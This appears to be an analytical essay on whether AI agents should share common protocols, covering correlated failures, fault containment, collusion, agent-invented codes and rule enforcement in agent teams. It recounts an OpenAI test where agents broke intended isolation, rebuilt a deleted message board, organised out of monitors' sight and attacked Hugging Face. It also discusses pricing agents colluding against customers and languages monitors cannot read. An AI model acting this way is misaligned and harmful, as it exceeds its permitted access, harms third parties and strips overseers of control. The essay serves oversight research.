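If each failure does the same damage, the expected damage is the same for the common standard as for the independent ones, though the common standard concentrates failures in rarer, larger events. But damage often grows faster than the number of failures, because customers of a broken payment system can switch only if another one still works. If damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected damage is 1 for the common standard and about 0.11 for the independent ones. The common standard would have to fail about one-ninth as often to match them.

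A shared standard might be less likely to have a serious flaw, because more reviewers would check it. Suppose each standard starts with a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and each reviewer finds half of all flaws. If ten reviewers check one standard each, the chance that a given standard still has a serious flaw falls to about 1 per cent. If all ten check the same standard and miss flaws independently, its chance falls to about 0.002 per cent. But ten copies of one language model might all miss the same flaws, and would then be little better than one reviewer.

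Flaws also differ in whether they are in a standard or in a program that implements it. Heartbleed, disclosed in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that implements the web's encryption standard. It left about half a million websites vulnerable, but sites that used other programs for the same standard were safe. KRACK, disclosed in 2017, was a flaw in the WPA2 standard for Wi-Fi, so it affected nearly every Wi-Fi device. Companies can therefore keep a common protocol and still avoid some shared failures by using different programs to implement it.

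Keeping protocols independent is harder than it sounds if AI writes the programs, because language models tend to choose the same programming languages and libraries. Ten protocols can also depend on the same component. If that component has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of total failure is at least 0.1 per cent, no matter how many protocols depend on it.

Researchers call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can do harm even without a failure. If many employers adopt the same screening algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them used before. Hammond and colleagues' survey of multi-agent risks includes correlated failures among similar agents.

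Sameness can hurt agents that need to spread out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents at a time chose which resource to use, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. The researchers put a number in each agent's prompt. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The table shows the results for two models, with 24 groups in each condition:

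| Model | Average jobs, same number | Average jobs, different numbers | Groups that finished all eight, same number | Groups that finished all eight, different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 5.12 | 7.25 | 0 | 9 |
| Gemini | 5.50 | 7.25 | 1 | 13 |

The agents requested the resource labelled A about equally often in both conditions, so the different numbers probably helped by stopping a whole group from making the same choice at once. This supports varying agents' inputs when they share a scarce resource, but not giving them different message formats. Varying the inputs also doesn't work for every model, since Anthropic's Haiku chose A whatever number it was given.

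### Does incompatibility contain damage?

Fragmentation can stop a fault from spreading because agents can't act on messages they can't read. Suppose each affected agent passes a corrupted instruction to three others. In a large well-mixed population with one protocol, the instruction will usually reach about 94 per cent of the agents. If the population uses four protocols equally, only a quarter of an agent's partners can read the instruction. Each affected agent therefore affects 0.75 others on average, and the fault dies out after reaching about four agents.

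The split has to be fairly even for this to work. If one protocol has 70 per cent of the agents, an affected agent in that group passes the fault on to 2.1 others on average, so the fault can still spread through most of the group. Groups that keep their own protocol for a long time also tend to deal mainly with their own members, as Morris's condition implies, so a fault can spread through one group while the rest are safe. Fragmentation is better at containing damage than at preventing it, and it also slows the spread of repairs.

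Converters weaken this protection. If they pass on a share c of the corrupted instructions that would otherwise stop at a border between protocols, each affected agent reaches

$$3\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}c\right)$$

others. This is above 1 once c exceeds one ninth. Converters that block 85 per cent of such instructions would therefore still let the fault spread through all four groups.

Converters also need oversight. The number of possible converters grows roughly with the square of the number of protocols, so going from ten protocols to twenty raises it from 45 to 190. Each converter can drop part of a record, and two companies may each assume that the other is checking it. Translating everything through one common format takes far fewer converters, but a flaw in that format can again affect everyone. But a monitored converter is a good place to keep a log or block a message, because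 all traffic between the two sides passes through it.

A similar argument applies to collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of the people they are supposed to serve. Incompatible protocols may stop some accidental contact, but they are a weak defence against agents that are trying to cooperate. Two sellers' agents that can't read each other's messages may still keep prices high. In a 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Language models can also use ordinary English when they share no protocol.

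### Published conventions and agent-made ones

So far these arguments have assumed that people wrote the protocols. If agents develop a convention themselves, there may be no manual for it:

| | One convention | Several conventions |
|---|---|---|
| **People made them** | One manual and one set of monitoring tools are enough, but a flaw can reach everyone. | Each needs its own tools, and someone has to watch the converters. Faults may stay in one part. |
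| **Agents made them** | There is no manual, but once someone has decoded the convention, they can read messages everywhere. | There is no manual, and people have to decode each convention separately. |

MCP belongs in the top left cell, and the rival shopping protocols ACP and UCP in the top right. An auditor can estimate the work of covering both shopping protocols by reading their specifications, but can't know in advance how long it will take to decode even one undocumented convention. The agents may also change that convention without notice while the auditor is still decoding it.

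A convention that agents create need not be hard to oversee if it is documented. For example, people can read the documents in which Agora's agents record their formats. A company could let agents choose a format on the condition that they publish a definition and stick to it.

### The message board of July 2026

The clearest real case of agents forming conventions out of sight comes from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, draws on the messages and the agents' reasoning to trace how several shared practices developed.

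One was the use of personal mailboxes. An agent created the first known mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but it never received a message. About five hours later, another agent had trouble with the length of the main message list and created an inbox, apparently without knowing about the first. An agent working on the same task started using it five hours after that. Later that day, a different agent saw another agent's new inbox and created its own, which eventually held 124 entries. METR counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July.

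Like other conventions, a mailbox was useless until other agents used it. The agents also developed rules for shared files. An agent could post "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone, or "VETO" to object to a plan. These rules worked unevenly. One agent announced an important step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

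Nobody had given the agents a protocol for this, which is further evidence that a lack of common protocols won't stop agents from communicating. Removing a channel didn't stop them for long either. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had cleared an earlier message board by 6 July, and agents rebuilt it by a different method two days later.

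The practices were partly visible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff traced it to an improvised message board. They decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. But OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face's systems ended. Knowing that the agents were communicating was evidently not enough for staff to understand what the agents were organising.

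Even afterwards, understanding the messages took a lot of work. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Most of the messages were in compressed English, so the individual words were usually recognisable. But the investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was usually an agent's name.

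The agents' shared habits made some of the analysis easier. Simple text patterns sorted about 93 per cent of the entries by type. That figure overstates how well the patterns worked, because 87 per cent of all entries were fragments of files. More than half of the roughly 152,000 other entries remained unsorted, although METR suspects that most of these were file fragments too.

### Can people read the languages that agents develop?

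Agents can drift much further from English, even when they have no reason to hide anything. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents treated an imaginary cube-shaped alien. One agent could see the symptoms and carry out treatments, while the other had the treatment instructions. Each character they sent used up a second of their time. Between some rounds, the agents could discuss their performance without a limit.

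With 2,000 characters per round, the agents kept to English. With 150 characters and a chance to talk between rounds, many invented codes. "@L12gA", "T1 lf gnt 12s" and "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" come from three runs and describe the same treatment, a gentle tone played near all six faces for 12 seconds. Codes differed between runs even when the agents used the same model, so separate groups would probably fall in the bottom right cell of the table.

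Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that people can't understand such languages. Much of their evidence is a measure of how poorly a language model trained on English text predicts the messages. This measure rose from about 320 to 1,700 under pressure, but unusual text isn't always unreadable. A person could guess much of "T1 lf gnt 12s" after seeing a few examples, though "@L12gA" would be harder.

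Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested people directly. OpenAI's GPT-4o described one of ten invented flags, and 15 people had to pick the right flag from the description. In one condition it used ordinary English, and in another it used a concise language it had made up. The participants did not get a dictionary for the invented language. A second copy of GPT-4o did the same task:

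| | Ordinary English | Invented language |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 85% | 43% |
| **GPT-4o** | 97% | 71% |

People did much better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, because many invented words contained pieces of English ones. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of the invented language, because the English descriptions could have five words while the invented ones had only one. Part of the drop must come from having less information.

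A dictionary should help human readers understand the invented language. In tests with models, a receiver that didn't know about the language scored about 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags than one that did, and 30 to 40 points lower on pictures of several geometric objects. The describing model had to define its words anyway, so saving the definitions for human readers would take almost no extra work.

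Overseers can also try to decode a language from its use. In GlossoGen, new agents learned a pair's code better when they saw more past rounds, even without seeing the discussions in which the pair had defined it. Llama 3.3 70B, which failed to invent a code, could sometimes learn one from a stronger model. These results are encouraging for monitoring, but they also mean that a few strong agents could spread an unreadable language through a population of weaker ones.

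Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that real monitors would have a harder task than these newcomers. The newcomers saw which action followed each message and could ask their partners what a code meant. A company that sees only the messages has much less evidence of what they mean.

Automatic tools for interpreting agents' messages are still at an early stage. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) looks for regular patterns in the messages, but tests its method on a simple signalling game between two agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that machine translation of agent-made languages sometimes invents details. An auditor can't tell a fluent but false translation from a correct one without checking it against what the agents did.

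The most practical lesson may be to avoid pushing agents away from English. A tight limit on message length saves money, but someone may later have to spend more working out what the agents said. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) studies how to prompt models to invent compact codes that other models can read, so some developers may also choose such codes deliberately.

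### Written rules and enforced ones

Even if people can read every message, they need the agents to follow the shared rules. Recent experiments with teams of agents suggest that writing the rules down helps but is not enough.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a team of one manager and eight programmers to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Software from ordinary teams caught fewer cases than software from a single agent. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the gap was 59 percentage points.

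The researchers then tried several changes to the teams. The table shows how many more cases the software caught than that of an ordinary team, averaged over five Claude models:

| Change | Gain in cases caught, percentage points |
|---|---|
| group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| shared safety document | 15.2 |
| one agent in charge of safety | 26.4 |
| safety document and agent in charge | 31.8 |
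| a single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own part of the work, but it did not make them more likely to test the finished software or find its faults. Agents in ordinary teams tended to leave these faults to others. Putting one agent in charge of safety corrected this, because that agent had permission to fix problems anywhere in the software. A shared convention may therefore do little for oversight if nobody is responsible for checking the whole system.

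The manager agent wrote the safety document in a shared folder. Much like Agora's format documents, it was a convention that an agent made and people could read. It's unclear how far the results apply elsewhere, since all the agents ran on Claude models and a second software task showed smaller gaps.

When a team's agents serve different people, their goals can also conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent that served everyone. In one task, patients' agents had to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 70.5 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent. The teams' rate rose to 95.3 per cent when all their agents received the same booking instructions, such as not to put an urgent patient on a waiting list and to complete the booking before ending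 the call.

Shared instructions were less effective when personal assistants placed a group order for food or booked a trip together. One user made a special request, such as only a side dish, and the test was whether the final order followed it. Instructions not to override other users or check out early helped Claude teams, but the teams still did much worse than the single agent.

The message format was not the problem here. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed orders and bookings, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But in only 47 to 67 per cent had that agent received it into its working context before it acted. Paliskara and colleagues therefore changed the ordering system so that no agent could check out with unread messages. They reran cases in which teams had failed, with and without this check:

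| Model | Request respected, plain rerun | Request respected, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 45.5% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.3% | 62.3% |

Agents could not skip the check, so it worked better than asking them to be careful. It was also easy to add because every order went through one server. With three competing ordering services, each operator would have to add its own check, and a hasty agent could still order through a service without one.
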